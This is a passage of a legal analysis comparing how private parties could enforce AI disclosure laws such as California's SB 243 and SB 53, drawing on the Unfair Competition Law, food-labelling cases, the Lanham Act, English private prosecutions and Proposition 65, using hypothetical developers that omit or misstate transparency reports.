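Suppose a faulty update removes the AI notice from a companion chatbot for all of September 2027, when all four laws will be in force. A reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The operator allows children to use the app, and the same four people use it in each state.

| User | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
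| Adult on the free version, unharmed | Nothing | Not covered | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adult who paid $20 because she thought a person was answering | $1,000 per violation | Not covered | $20, or up to $60 if the judge triples it | $1,000 per violation |
| 15-year-old, upset for a few days on learning the truth | $1,000 per violation, if brief distress is an injury in fact | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 per violation, if brief distress is an injury in fact |
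| 15-year-old with serious emotional distress and $3,000 in treatment costs | Actual damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater | Actual damages | Probably nothing | Actual damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater |

The paying adult's award depends on what counts as a "violation," which neither California nor Oregon defines. If the whole month is one violation, she gets $1,000. If each day of use is a separate violation and she used the app every day, she gets $30,000 for a $20 loss. Either way, she must show that the missing notice caused her to pay, so she gets nothing if she would have subscribed knowing it was an AI.

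These sums add up quickly for a popular app. If 10,000 Californians could each prove what she did, the operator would owe them at least $10 million. That is ten times the most SB 53 allows for a single violation by a developer that conceals its biological weapons test results. Prosecutors could add a penalty under Adam's Law, which would be at most $1 million for 200 affected children with one negligent violation each.

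### Why the model fits catastrophic-risk reports badly

The operator of a companion chatbot owes the required notice to the user, who is also the person the notice protects, and it is clear what a missing notice would have said. Reports on catastrophic risk protect people less directly. A researcher, official or journalist reads the report, notices a weakness and presses the developer to fix it, and the people who benefit may never have heard of the model. If the developer publishes nothing, it is hard to identify anyone who missed a warning they would have acted on.

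Suppose California copied SB 243's private suit word for word into SB 53, and the small company that paid Developer A $240 for a year's access sued over the missing transparency report. The company would not need to prove fault or find a false statement, and the $1,000 minimum and the fee award would make the case worth bringing. But it would still have to show an injury that resulted from the missing report. As in a deception suit, that depends on what the report would have contained, which only Developer A knows. People who never bought the product, who make up most of those at risk, could not sue, even for an order to publish the report, because SB 243 allows both damages and injunctions only for someone who has been injured.

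Even if a disaster injured people, the copied clause would do little for them. To use it, the victims of an attack planned with a model's help would have to prove that the missing report would have led somebody to prevent the attack. They would do better to sue over the unsafe model itself, as the families suing chatbot companies have done, and a $1,000 minimum would be trivial in a case of that size. By then it would also be too late for the report to serve its purpose of letting outsiders see the danger while the developer can still reduce it.

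## California's Unfair Competition Law: suing over a breach of another statute

SB 53 gives customers no right to sue, but some might sue over a breach of it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice has to fit only one of the three adjectives. Both private claimants and the Attorney General can sue under this law, and the Attorney General has used it to sue OpenAI.

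A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, but the test for unfairness is unsettled. In the litigation that led to the California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), an appeal court identified three tests and applied all of them. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and this branch fits SB 53 best. A claimant would not have to argue that releasing a model without a transparency report was deceptive or unfair, because SB 53 already forbids it. The claimant would still have to show that the breach cost them money.

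### Borrowing a law that only public lawyers can enforce

In a leading case on borrowing, a company called Stop Youth Addiction sued the supermarket chain Lucky Stores for selling cigarettes to children, which is a crime under California's Penal Code. The relevant section provided for a criminal charge or a civil action by a city attorney, county counsel or district attorney, and gave nobody else a right to sue. Lucky argued that a private company therefore could not use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the section indirectly.

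Justice Werdegar (1998), writing for a six-to-one majority in *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.*, rejected that argument. She reasoned that the company was enforcing the Unfair Competition Law and using the Penal Code only to define what was unlawful, so it did not matter whether the Penal Code allowed private suits. She also relied on a provision that the Unfair Competition Law's remedies add to those in other laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". Legislators had provided otherwise when they wanted to, as in an item-pricing law that makes its own remedies "the exclusive remedies available to any person".

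*Rose* concerned a disclosure law, and the evidence against private suits was stronger. The federal Truth in Savings Act regulates what banks tell customers about their accounts. Customers could sue for damages under it for ten years, until Congress's repeal of that right took effect in 2001. Bank of America's customers then sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging breaches of the same disclosure rules. The court allowed the claim because Congress had kept a clause preserving state laws consistent with the act. It held that another statute blocks a suit under the Unfair Competition Law only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. It did not decide whether the result would differ if the Unfair Competition Law allowed damages.

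These cases give a claimant a good argument for suing over a breach of SB 53. The act's penalty section reserves only the penalty for the Attorney General, and private claimants cannot seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. Section 5(c), which preserves remedies under existing law, resembles the clause that helped the bank's customers. Under section 5(b), judges must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

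A developer would reply that California's legislators chose the Attorney General to enforce the disclosure duties and employees to sue over retaliation. It could also argue that a suit over a breach of SB 53 is not a remedy under "existing law", the phrase used in section 5(c), because no such suit was possible before SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law is decades older than SB 53, and on the reasoning in *Rose* the remedy comes from that law, even when the claim is based on a breach of another statute.

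If private claimants can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of SB 53, they could also sue smaller frontier developers, which owe no penalty for breaking their duties under that statute.

### What counts as lost money

When Stop Youth Addiction sued, a claimant could sue without having lost anything. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the mother of the group's lawyer headed it, that his law office had incorporated it, and that many retailers had paid him small settlements. Some businesses and lawyers complained that attorneys were suing small firms without any injured client, and in 2004 California voters approved Proposition 64 to stop such suits.

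Since then, a private claimant must have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. A claimant who meets this test can also represent others if the case follows class-action rules, according to the provisions quoted in the California Supreme Court's 2009 decision *In re Tobacco II Cases*.

The economic loss needed to sue can be tiny. In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over working locks allegedly mislabelled "Made in U.S.A." The buyers had lost money because they would not have bought the locks, or would have paid less, if the labels had been accurate. Justice Evans (2023), in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, confirmed that an "identifiable trifle" of economic loss is enough. A $240 subscription easily meets that test. Even severe distress doesn't count, and neither does living with a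 greater risk of disaster. People who use a chatbot for free will usually have no qualifying loss.

Showing that the breach caused the loss is harder. In *Tobacco II*, where smokers sued over decades of allegedly deceptive advertising, the court held that a claimant using the fraudulent branch must actually have relied on the deception. WilmerHale's *Client Alert on In re Tobacco II Cases* notes that the deception need not be the only or even the decisive cause of the loss, and that the court did not decide what the unlawful and unfair branches require.

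*Kwikset* did not settle this either, because it ruled only on misrepresentation. Nobody alleged a misrepresentation in the Aetna case, and Evans required a causal connection between the practice and the loss. She doubted that the stricter causation rules of negligence law apply, but did not have to decide. So a claim about Developer B's false pathogen figure would probably require reliance even if the lawyer presented it as a breach of SB 53. A claim about Developer A's missing report would need some causal link, but it is unclear how strong.

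A private claimant who meets these requirements can win only restitution and an injunction. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages or lawyers' fees, although a separate California statute allows fees in some cases that benefit the public. The company that paid $240 could get at most $240 in restitution, and a judge might order less because the company did use the service. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties, and since a 2023 amendment they can make a defendant give up its profits, according to Steptoe (2024).

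### When an organisation's staff time is a loss

A watchdog group normally buys nothing from the company it watches, but the Aetna ruling gives it another way to show a loss. In 2009 the health insurer Aetna adopted a policy to reduce the number of patients its doctors referred outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents more than 37,000 physicians, believed the policy interfered with medical judgment. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a guide for members, helping affected doctors and asking two state agencies to act. The association sued in 2012, about two years after it learned of the policy.

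Aetna argued that the association had only done its ordinary work, and two lower courts ruled against the association. A unanimous California Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that staff hours have economic value and are limited even when staff are salaried, so the association could not spend the hours it used on Aetna's policy on other projects. The court also rejected the argument that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to respond, because Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors would complain to the association and that it would try to help them.

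Under the ruling, the organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be independent of the lawsuit. Aetna and its supporters had warned that a lawyer could found a group with a vague purpose, have it write a few letters and then sue whole industries. Evans answered that such a group would struggle to prove that it had diverted anyone from real work. The court decided only that the association had enough evidence of its loss to go to trial.

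Two earlier cases show what counts as a loss. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. When it discovered that a Napa restaurant was still serving it, its staff spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban, and an appeal court accepted the staff time as a loss. In the other case, a licensed bail agency sued an unlicensed competitor and claimed the cost of investigating it as a loss. The court rejected this because the agency had spent the money gathering evidence for its lawsuit.

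In *Aetna*, the California Supreme Court relied partly on federal rulings that had let organisations sue over resources they spent responding to a defendant's conduct. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court read those rulings narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, holding that a group cannot create its own standing by spending money to oppose a policy. That decision doesn't bind California judges interpreting a California statute, but a developer could cite it in asking them to narrow the *Aetna* rule.

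### The closest precedent: disclosing efforts against slavery

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 resembles SB 53 more closely than the cigarette or banking laws do. It applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have more than $100 million in yearly worldwide receipts. These companies must state on their websites to what extent, if at all, they check their supply chains for slavery, audit suppliers, demand certificates from suppliers, hold staff accountable and train staff. A company that does none of these things can comply by saying so on its website.

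Like SB 53, the act relies on the Attorney General for enforcement, but its restriction is worded more broadly, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

| | Supply Chains Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause reserves | The "exclusive remedy for a violation of this section" | "A civil penalty described in this section" |
| For whom | An action "brought by the Attorney General for injunctive relief" | An action "brought only by the Attorney General" |
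| What the act preserves | Remedies "for a violation of any other state or federal law" | "Any rights or remedies under existing law" |

The only remedy for a breach of the Supply Chains Act is an injunction, which the Act reserves for the Attorney General. An injunction is also the main remedy a private claimant would want under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* accordingly describes the Attorney General's authority to seek one as exclusive. By contrast, a private suit over SB 53 for an injunction or a refund would not seek a remedy reserved for the Attorney General.

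California's legislators could have made the Attorney General the only enforcer of all of SB 53. A social media law, *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 27006*, provides that its whole chapter "may only be enforced" by the Attorney General. Because that law came before SB 53, it is better evidence than the later Adam's Law that legislators chose SB 53's narrower wording deliberately.

Some claimants have tried to base Unfair Competition Law claims even on breaches of the Supply Chains Act. Faegre Baker Daniels' *What Retailers Need to Know About the California Transparency in Supply Chains* explains that they relied on the Act's sentence preserving remedies for violations of other laws, which they took to include the Unfair Competition Law. But the best-known suits took a different route and failed because of the safe-harbour rule.

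Under *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 decision of the California Supreme Court, a claimant cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that legislators have permitted, or where they have "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". Legislators do not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it. The court gave the example of the statute that defines robbery, which does not make murder unlawful but does not make it lawful either.

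In *Barber v. Nestle*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in 2015, buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued because some of its seafood probably came from boats off Thailand and Indonesia that used forced labour. They wanted Nestlé to tell shoppers this at the point of sale, and claimed they would not have bought the food if they had known. They did not allege that Nestlé had broken the Supply Chains Act. The judge found that legislators had already considered how much companies should tell consumers about forced labour and had settled on a website statement. He held that this created a safe harbour, and dismissed the case without allowing the buyers to amend their complaint.

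Spero (2016), in *Dana v. Hershey Co*, dismissed a similar suit over child labour in the Ivory Coast. According to *McCoy v. Nestle USA, Inc et al*, every court that had considered the issue had rejected a duty to disclose such labour on packaging. Faegre Drinker's *No Duty to Disclose Labor Issues on Product Labels* notes that companies won several of these cases by pointing to their compliance with the Supply Chains Act.

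These rulings would help a developer that had complied with SB 53. Suppose a customer demanded that it publish its quarterly assessments of risks from internal use. Legislators removed such a duty from the bill, so a judge could easily find that they had considered and rejected it. The customer's best reply would be that section 5(c) also preserves duties under other laws, whereas the equivalent sentence in the Supply Chains Act mentions only remedies. The rulings would help Developer A much less, because it published nothing and SB 53 does not permit that.

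The judge in the cat food case saw no reason why a safe harbour should protect false statements, so he also considered eight passages from Nestlé's policy documents. One said that a supplier "must under no circumstances" use forced labour. He concluded that no reasonable consumer reading the documents in context would believe that every supplier complied. Nestlé had described what it expected of suppliers and admitted that some did not yet meet those expectations.

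A developer that writes "we aim to test every model before release" could make a similar defence. The defence is weaker where the framework contains a firm promise, because a developer has more control over its own testing than Nestlé had over fishing boats. SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, while the Supply Chains Act does not require companies to fight slavery.

### The same argument about training data

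California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material or personal information. It does not assign enforcement to any agency, which leaves even more room for borrowing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the Attorney General and private parties to enforce it by suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

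Shen and colleagues consider the private route limited. A novelist whose books a developer used without permission may have lost money as a result, but the Unfair Competition Law would require her to show a loss caused by the developer's failure to disclose the copying. She could win only an injunction or restitution, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement. Developers also risk little from public enforcement, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues add that disclosure can invite a copyright or privacy suit, so a developer may reasonably decide that not disclosing is safer.

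The documents developers publish under SB 53 could also lead to lawsuits. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), expected that consumers could use developers' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. That would help users of Developer B more than users of Developer A, because Developer A has disclosed nothing.

### A paying user, a rival and a watchdog

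If courts allow claimants to borrow SB 53, the small company that paid Developer A $240 could argue, as the lock buyers did, that it would have refused to buy or paid less if it had known that A had skipped the report. It could also argue that A had no right to release the model without the report, an argument with a longer history in food law.

A's best argument is that few customers look for a transparency report, and that anyone who did would have seen before paying that there was none. That leaves a fairly small group of customers with a convincing claim, such as a business that was already subscribed when A switched it to a new model without a report, and that then renewed believing A had published one.

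A customer that chose Developer B because of its false pathogen figure could sue under the fraudulent branch as well as the unlawful one. The fraudulent branch matters if B made an honest mistake, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and the mistake might not breach the act. Under *Cel-Tech*, exempting a statement from SB 53's own ban is not the same as permitting it, so the customer could still argue that the figure was likely to deceive.

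A rival developer has different strengths as a plaintiff. The Unfair Competition Law protects competitors as well as consumers, and the legislature found in SB 53 that transparency can advance competition. The developer Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory", according to the IAPP. A rival that paid for proper testing could claim that A saved money by skipping it, released its model earlier and took customers who would otherwise have bought from the rival.

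The rival would have to prove that those customers left because of the breach, when they might have preferred A's model or its price. The bail agency failed on this point too. The court found that its customers had gone to the unlicensed competitor because legislators had created a cheaper way to pay bail, not because the competitor lacked a licence. The rival's own spending on compliance would not help, because SB 53 would have required it whatever A did. Nor could the rival recover its lost sales, since restitution does not cover them. It could win an injunction, but suing might prompt A's lawyers to look for breaches in the rival's own reports.

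A watchdog such as the Midas Project might have the best chance against A, the developer that is hardest for customers to sue. A group that warns the public based on transparency reports can't do so if there is no report. If its staff drop other projects to find out what A tested from other sources, advise worried users and press the Attorney General to act, the time they spend resembles the time the medical association spent on Aetna's policy. Unlike a customer, the group would not have to prove that the report would have changed anyone's decision to buy.

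A would argue that the group monitors AI companies every day, so the missing report didn't divert its staff from other work. A would also describe the research as preparation for a lawsuit, which doesn't count as diversion. The group would need records of what its staff had planned to do instead, and evidence that it had tried to solve the problem without suing. The group would be in a weaker position against B or C, because comparing published documents to find a false figure or a broken promise looks more like its normal work.

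Users and rivals would have the most trouble proving that the breach caused them to lose money. The missing report is easy to prove, and the California Supreme Court's rulings on borrowing favour claimants and fit SB 53's wording better than the Supply Chains Act's. But the Unfair Competition Law requires a loss "as a result of" the breach, and SB 53's reports concern disasters that seldom affect what a customer pays. A watchdog would have the most trouble proving that its staff time was really diverted from other work and not spent building a case.

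A watchdog that won its case would get no money for itself, because it paid A nothing. It could get an order requiring A to publish the report, but A could probably make that order unnecessary by publishing the report late but before trial.

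## Food labels: an offence that needs no deceived buyer

Developer A's customer could argue that A had no right to sell access to its model without publishing a transparency report. American food buyers have made a similar argument for years, because US law makes it a crime to sell food with an unlawful label, even if nobody read the label. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that the label affected anyone, but buyers seeking refunds and competitors suing over lost sales usually do.

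### Selling misbranded food

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bans the shipment of "misbranded" food and drugs across state lines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, packaged food is misbranded if its label lacks a required item, such as the maker's name and address, the quantity, the ingredients or the nutrition facts, or if the label is "false or misleading in any particular". Congress left the word "material" out of that phrase, although it used the word in the same paragraph for the advertising of certain vitamin and mineral products. A false statement on a food label can therefore be an offence even if no reasonable shopper would care about it, whereas SB 53 bans only materially false statements.

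A missing item is easier to prove than a misleading label. An inspector can see that a tin has no ingredient list. To show that a label is misleading, the government needs evidence of what the tin contains or how shoppers would understand the words.

The government does not have to prove in either case that the seller knew about the defect. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him personally of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that modern consumers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, so Congress had put the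 risk on people who at least had the opportunity to find out. He admitted that this could be hard on an innocent person, but trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to use good sense. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly chosen to punish executives for offences in which they took no part.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about contaminated food rather than labels. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a chain with 874 stores. Its president, John Park, had left sanitation to subordinates, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned him about another warehouse. The trial judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the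 violation and failed to do so. In his defence, an executive can offer evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent it. Burger also noted that the Senate voted in 1948 to punish only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the change before passing the bill.

The penalty section, which comes after *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code, allows up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both, without proof of intent. General federal sentencing law now permits larger fines. The section's maximum rises to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offender or someone who intended to defraud or mislead. A shop that bought the food in good faith can avoid the lesser penalties if its supplier signed a guarantee that the food was not misbranded.

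Only the government can enforce these rules. According to the U.S. Code's *Proceedings in name of United States* (2023), enforcement proceedings must be "by and in the name of the United States". Since the 1990s, states have also been able to bring civil cases over certain labelling defects after giving the federal government 30 days' notice. These defects include missing ingredient lists and nutrition facts, but not breaches of the general ban on false or misleading labels. Congress thus let more public bodies enforce the duties that are easiest to check.

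### The buyer who never read the label

California's Sherman Law adopts the federal food labelling rules and makes it unlawful to sell, hold or receive misbranded food. Buyers can sue under the Unfair Competition Law over a breach of the Sherman Law if they lost money as a result. In the 2010s, lawyers for food buyers developed a theory under which every buyer had lost money.

The *Opening Brief of Appellant* (2015), filed for Chad Brazil in his case against the fruit company Dole, argues that Dole's fruit was misbranded, so Dole could not lawfully sell it and Brazil could not lawfully possess it. It argues that food nobody may sell is worth nothing, so Brazil lost the full price he paid, whether or not he had read the words that made the fruit misbranded. The brief adds that food can be misbranded for reasons a shopper could never discover from the label, such as packing in an unregistered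 factory, and that requiring buyers to have relied on the label would leave buyers of such food with no claim.

Brazil's lawyers relied on two California appeal court decisions. In one, a customer had bought supplements containing a steroid that was illegal to sell without a prescription. In the other, *Medrazo* (2012), a woman had bought a motorcycle without a tag that the law required the dealer to attach. They read both decisions to mean that the buyer could sue because the seller had no right to make the sale.

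The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, mostly disagreed in *Chad Brazil v. Dole Packaged Foods, LLC* (2016). Brazil had read "All Natural Fruit" on the package, and the fruit contained synthetic citric and ascorbic acid. The judges revived that claim because a jury could find that the phrase would mislead a reasonable consumer. But he had not seen the statements on Dole's website before buying, so they could not have influenced him, and the judges rejected his claim that those statements made the fruit illegal. They called the idea that he risked prosecution for possessing it "outlandish".

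The judges also rejected a full refund, because Brazil had not proved that the fruit was worthless. Buyers could recover only the extra they had paid because of the phrase "All Natural Fruit". If a $3 tub would have sold for $2.80 without those words, a misled buyer would get 20 cents. Brazil's lawyers had not shown how to calculate that amount for all buyers, so they could not seek refunds for the whole group.

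In *Swearingen v. Pacific Foods of Oregon, Inc*, a 2017 Northern District of California decision about the term "evaporated cane juice", other buyers called their claim one of strict liability and argued that an illegal sale was enough without reliance. Judge Donato had already rejected that argument once, and he dismissed the case for good.

### Why judges insisted on reliance

Judges gave two main reasons. The California Supreme Court had held in *Kwikset* that a buyer who complains of a misrepresentation must have relied on it, even when the claim rests on a breach of another law. The trial judge in Brazil's case added that voters had passed Proposition 64 to stop suits by people who had never seen the defendant's advertising. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief* (2014), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed in a case against the yoghurt maker Chobani, made both points on behalf of business.

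There is probably a practical reason too. Frankfurter could accept a harsh rule because he trusted prosecutors to leave trivial cases alone, and the FDA can respond to a minor defect with a written warning. A lawyer who earns a share of the refunds has less reason to pass over trivial cases. If any labelling mistake entitled every buyer to a full refund, the companies with the most customers would face the largest claims, however harmless the mistake.

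The steroid decision fits this reasoning, because the steroid was illegal to sell whatever its label said. The motorcycle decision is harder to reconcile with it, since the missing tag did not make the motorcycle any worse. That case, however, concerned missing information, whereas Brazil complained of false statements. In *Tobacco II*, the court acknowledged that reliance "has no application" to many types of unfair business practice, and failing to attach a document may be one of them.

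A buyer who did read the label may not have to prove that it was deceptive. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bruton v. Gerber Products Company* (2017), a mother challenged nutrient and sugar claims that FDA rules barred from baby food. She argued that shoppers would think Gerber's food better than that of competitors who obeyed the rules. Her deception claim failed because the competitors' labels made many of the same illegal statements. Her claim that the labels were unlawful survived, because the FDA rules apply whether or not a label is likely to deceive anyone. A judge could follow both this decision about what makes a label unlawful and the one in Brazil's case, which concerned whether an unlawful statement had cost the buyer money. Neither is binding precedent.

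In its binding decision in *Davidson v. Sprout Foods, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reinstated a claim by parents over pouches of baby food with labels such as "3g of Protein". The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a business-side legal group, notes that the parents did not allege that these statements were false, only that the law forbade them on food for children under two. The trial judge had dismissed the claim because only the government may enforce the federal food act. The appeal judges reasoned that Congress had allowed states to adopt identical labelling rules and the parents were enforcing California's. Bloomberg Law's *Sprout Foods Unlawful Nutritional Content Claims Get Reinstated* (2024) reports that the parents' fraud-based claims stayed dismissed for lack of detail.

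That ruling may not last. In *Bubak v. Golo* (9th Cir. 2025), one judge wrote separately to urge the court to overrule it in a suitable case, endorsing an earlier dissent that called such claims "parasitic copying" of federal requirements. Claimants who borrow SB 53 do not face this problem now, because no equivalent federal act exists. They would face it if Congress passed an AI disclosure law that only federal officials could enforce and left the states free to copy it.

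### The competitor who lost sales

A food company can also sue a competitor under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark statute that bans false advertising. In the best-known food case, POM Wonderful, which sold a pomegranate-blueberry juice blend, sued Coca-Cola over the label of a competing blend. The label prominently displayed the words "pomegranate" and "blueberry", although the product contained only 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014). Smaller print called it a flavoured blend of five juices.

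Coca-Cola argued that its label met the FDA's rules and, as JD Supra reports, that POM was using the Lanham Act to get around the ban on private enforcement of the food act. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for POM, according to SCOTUSblog's *POM Wonderful LLC v. The Coca Cola Company*. Justice Kennedy reasoned that POM was enforcing the Lanham Act, not the food act, much as Werdegar had reasoned about cigarettes and the Unfair Competition Law. A company can therefore comply with every disclosure rule and still have to defend its label against a competitor. But POM had to prove that the label misled people, and in 2016 a jury found for Coca-Cola.

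*Lexmark v. Static Control*, which the Supreme Court decided a few months before the POM case, defines who may bring such a suit. Static Control made chips that let other firms refill Lexmark's used printer cartridges, and it alleged that Lexmark had told those firms the chips were illegal to use. The Court let Static Control sue although the two companies did not compete directly. Under the ruling, a claimant needs a commercial interest in its reputation or sales and a loss that flows directly from the deception, usually because misled customers took their business elsewhere. A consumer who buys a disappointing product because of a false advertisement cannot sue under this act, and neither can a watchdog group with no commercial interest of its own.

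The claimant must prove that the advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was material and likely to deceive many of the people it reached, and that it probably reduced the claimant's sales or harmed its reputation. The claimant need not prove intent, and judges generally presume deception if the statement is literally false. The remedies include an injunction, the defendant's profits and up to three times the claimant's damages. A competitor can therefore recover lost sales, which it cannot do under the Unfair Competition Law.

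### Private prosecutors in England

English food law also punishes sellers without proof of intent. Under section 15 of the Food Safety Act 1990, it is an offence to sell food with a label that falsely describes it or is likely to mislead people about its nature, substance or quality. Section 21 gives sellers a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Failing to declare an allergen is an offence in itself, but for most other omissions an official first serves an improvement notice, and the seller commits an offence only by failing to comply with it.

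*Smedleys v Breed* (1974), decided under an earlier act, shows how harsh a strict food offence can be. A shopper found a caterpillar in a tin of peas. The company had produced about 3.5 million tins that season and received four complaints, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction.

In England a private person can usually start a criminal case. Section 6 of the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985 preserves this right, and the prosecutor does not have to be a victim or show any loss. The RSPCA, an animal charity, has brought many prosecutions this way. Prosecuting some offences requires an official's consent, but the Food Safety Act does not appear to require it for labelling offences. The Director of Public Prosecutions can take over a private case and stop it.

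The right to prosecute privately can be misused. The Post Office used it to prosecute hundreds of its own branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software, in one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. A developer could likewise prosecute a competitor for self-interested reasons.

### A missing report and a false one

The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI impose civil, not criminal, penalties for breaching their disclosure duties. The first two rows of this table therefore cover a hypothetical state that borrows the food offences. The other two apply existing law to Developer A's missing transparency report and to Developer B's false one, which reported a result of 2 out of 100 on pathogen questions instead of 20.

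| Who brings the case | What they must prove against A | What they must prove against B |
|---|---|---|
| Public prosecutor, under the US food offence | A released the model without a report | The figure was false, even if by honest mistake |
| Private prosecutor, under the English model | The same, but A can plead due diligence | The same, but B can plead due diligence |
| Customer, under California's food-label cases | Unsettled, but at least that the missing report cost them money | They saw the figure and it influenced the purchase |
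| Competitor, under the Lanham Act | No claim over silence alone | The figure was false advertising that took customers from the competitor |

A customer of A would rely on the motorcycle decision. But unlike food law, which bans the sale of misbranded food, SB 53 doesn't expressly ban the sale of a model without a report. It requires the developer to publish one by the time of release, so a judge could find that A's omission was unlawful but its sale was not. Even if the sale was unlawful, the customer has had a year's use of a working model and would struggle to prove that it was worthless and recover the full $240. Most judges would also be alarmed by the effect of allowing full refunds, since a developer with a million such customers would owe them $240 million if it forgot to list the languages its model supports.

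A competitor that reported its own results honestly has a better case against B. Suppose its model helped on 12 of the 100 questions. Going by B's published figure, the competitor's model would look six times worse than B's when it was actually safer. If a hospital group's purchasing records show that it rejected the competitor because of that comparison, they would be strong evidence of a lost sale. B would reply that it published the report because the law required it, not to attract customers. That defence would be weaker if B's sales staff had sent the report to the hospital group or B had repeated the figure in its marketing. The competitor would have no Lanham Act claim over A's missing report unless A had made some other statement that the omission made misleading. Some European countries let competitors sue over the missing document itself.

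Under the English model, a group like the Midas Project could prosecute A without being a customer, a competitor or a victim. It would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but a copy of A's website and the release date might be enough. A could avoid conviction by proving, for example, that it had checked the report and scheduled it for publication, and that an outside web host had failed. B could plead due diligence if two people had checked the figure against the test records and a software fault had changed it afterwards. But the group would first have to prove that B's figure was false, with no power to search B's offices for the records.

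## California's Proposition 65: warnings that anyone may enforce

California's Proposition 65 lets people sue in civil court without having lost anything, much as England lets them bring private prosecutions. The ballot measure, which voters approved in November 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. If a business gives no warning, "any person in the public interest" may sue it. That person need not have bought the product, and no customer needs to have relied on a label or fallen ill. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026), private enforcers sent more than 2,600 notices of alleged violations in roughly the first half of 2026.

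### What each side has to prove

California publishes a list of about 900 chemicals that it considers known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses must start warning about a chemical within twelve months of its listing. The *Safe Drinking Water And Toxic Enforcement Act Of 1986* (Justia, 2010) bars a business from "knowingly and intentionally" exposing anyone to a listed chemical without first giving a "clear and reasonable warning". A label, a sign or a newspaper notice can be enough. Public bodies and businesses with fewer than 10 employees are exempt.

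The requirement that a business act "knowingly" is a weak test of fault. State regulations define the word as knowing that the exposure is happening, so a business that has never heard of the law can still break it. A business that keeps selling a product after receiving a notice that names it and the chemical will struggle to deny that it knew.

The claimant has to prove an exposure and the lack of a clear warning, but not falsity, materiality, reliance or injury. The business can win by proving that the exposure is too small to require a warning. For a chemical that causes cancer, it must show that a lifetime of exposure at that level poses no significant risk. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it must show that exposure at 1,000 times the level would have no observable effect. If a mug releases 0.2 micrograms of such a chemical a day, the business needs evidence that 200 micrograms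 a day would have no observable effect. The state has published safe levels for many chemicals, so the business doesn't have to argue about the toxicology of those chemicals, but it still has to measure the exposure.

CalChamber, California's main business lobby, objects in *Proposition 65* (2025) that the rule treats defendants as "guilty until proven innocent". But the reversed burden also deals with the problem that defeats Developer A's customers, who can't show what the missing report would have contained. A Proposition 65 claimant has to find the chemical in the mug but doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous at that dose. If the company never measured the dose, the lack of data counts against the company.

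### From the notice to the settlement

Before suing, a claimant must send a notice and wait more than 60 days. In January 2025 the Center for Environmental Health, a California non-profit, began sending notices about bisphenol S, a chemical in the coating of some till receipts. The notices went to the Attorney General, district attorneys and businesses including the cosmetics chain Aesop, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *[Proposed] Consent Judgment*.

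The notice comes with a certificate of merit, in which the claimant's lawyer declares that they have consulted someone with relevant expertise who has reviewed the data, and that they believe there is "a reasonable and meritorious case". The supporting evidence goes to the Attorney General, who must keep it confidential. A 2026 notice to a packing company and two grocery chains, which includes Shabatian's *Certificate of Merit*, lists that evidence as "only sent to Attorney General". The business may therefore have to decide whether to settle before seeing the laboratory results.

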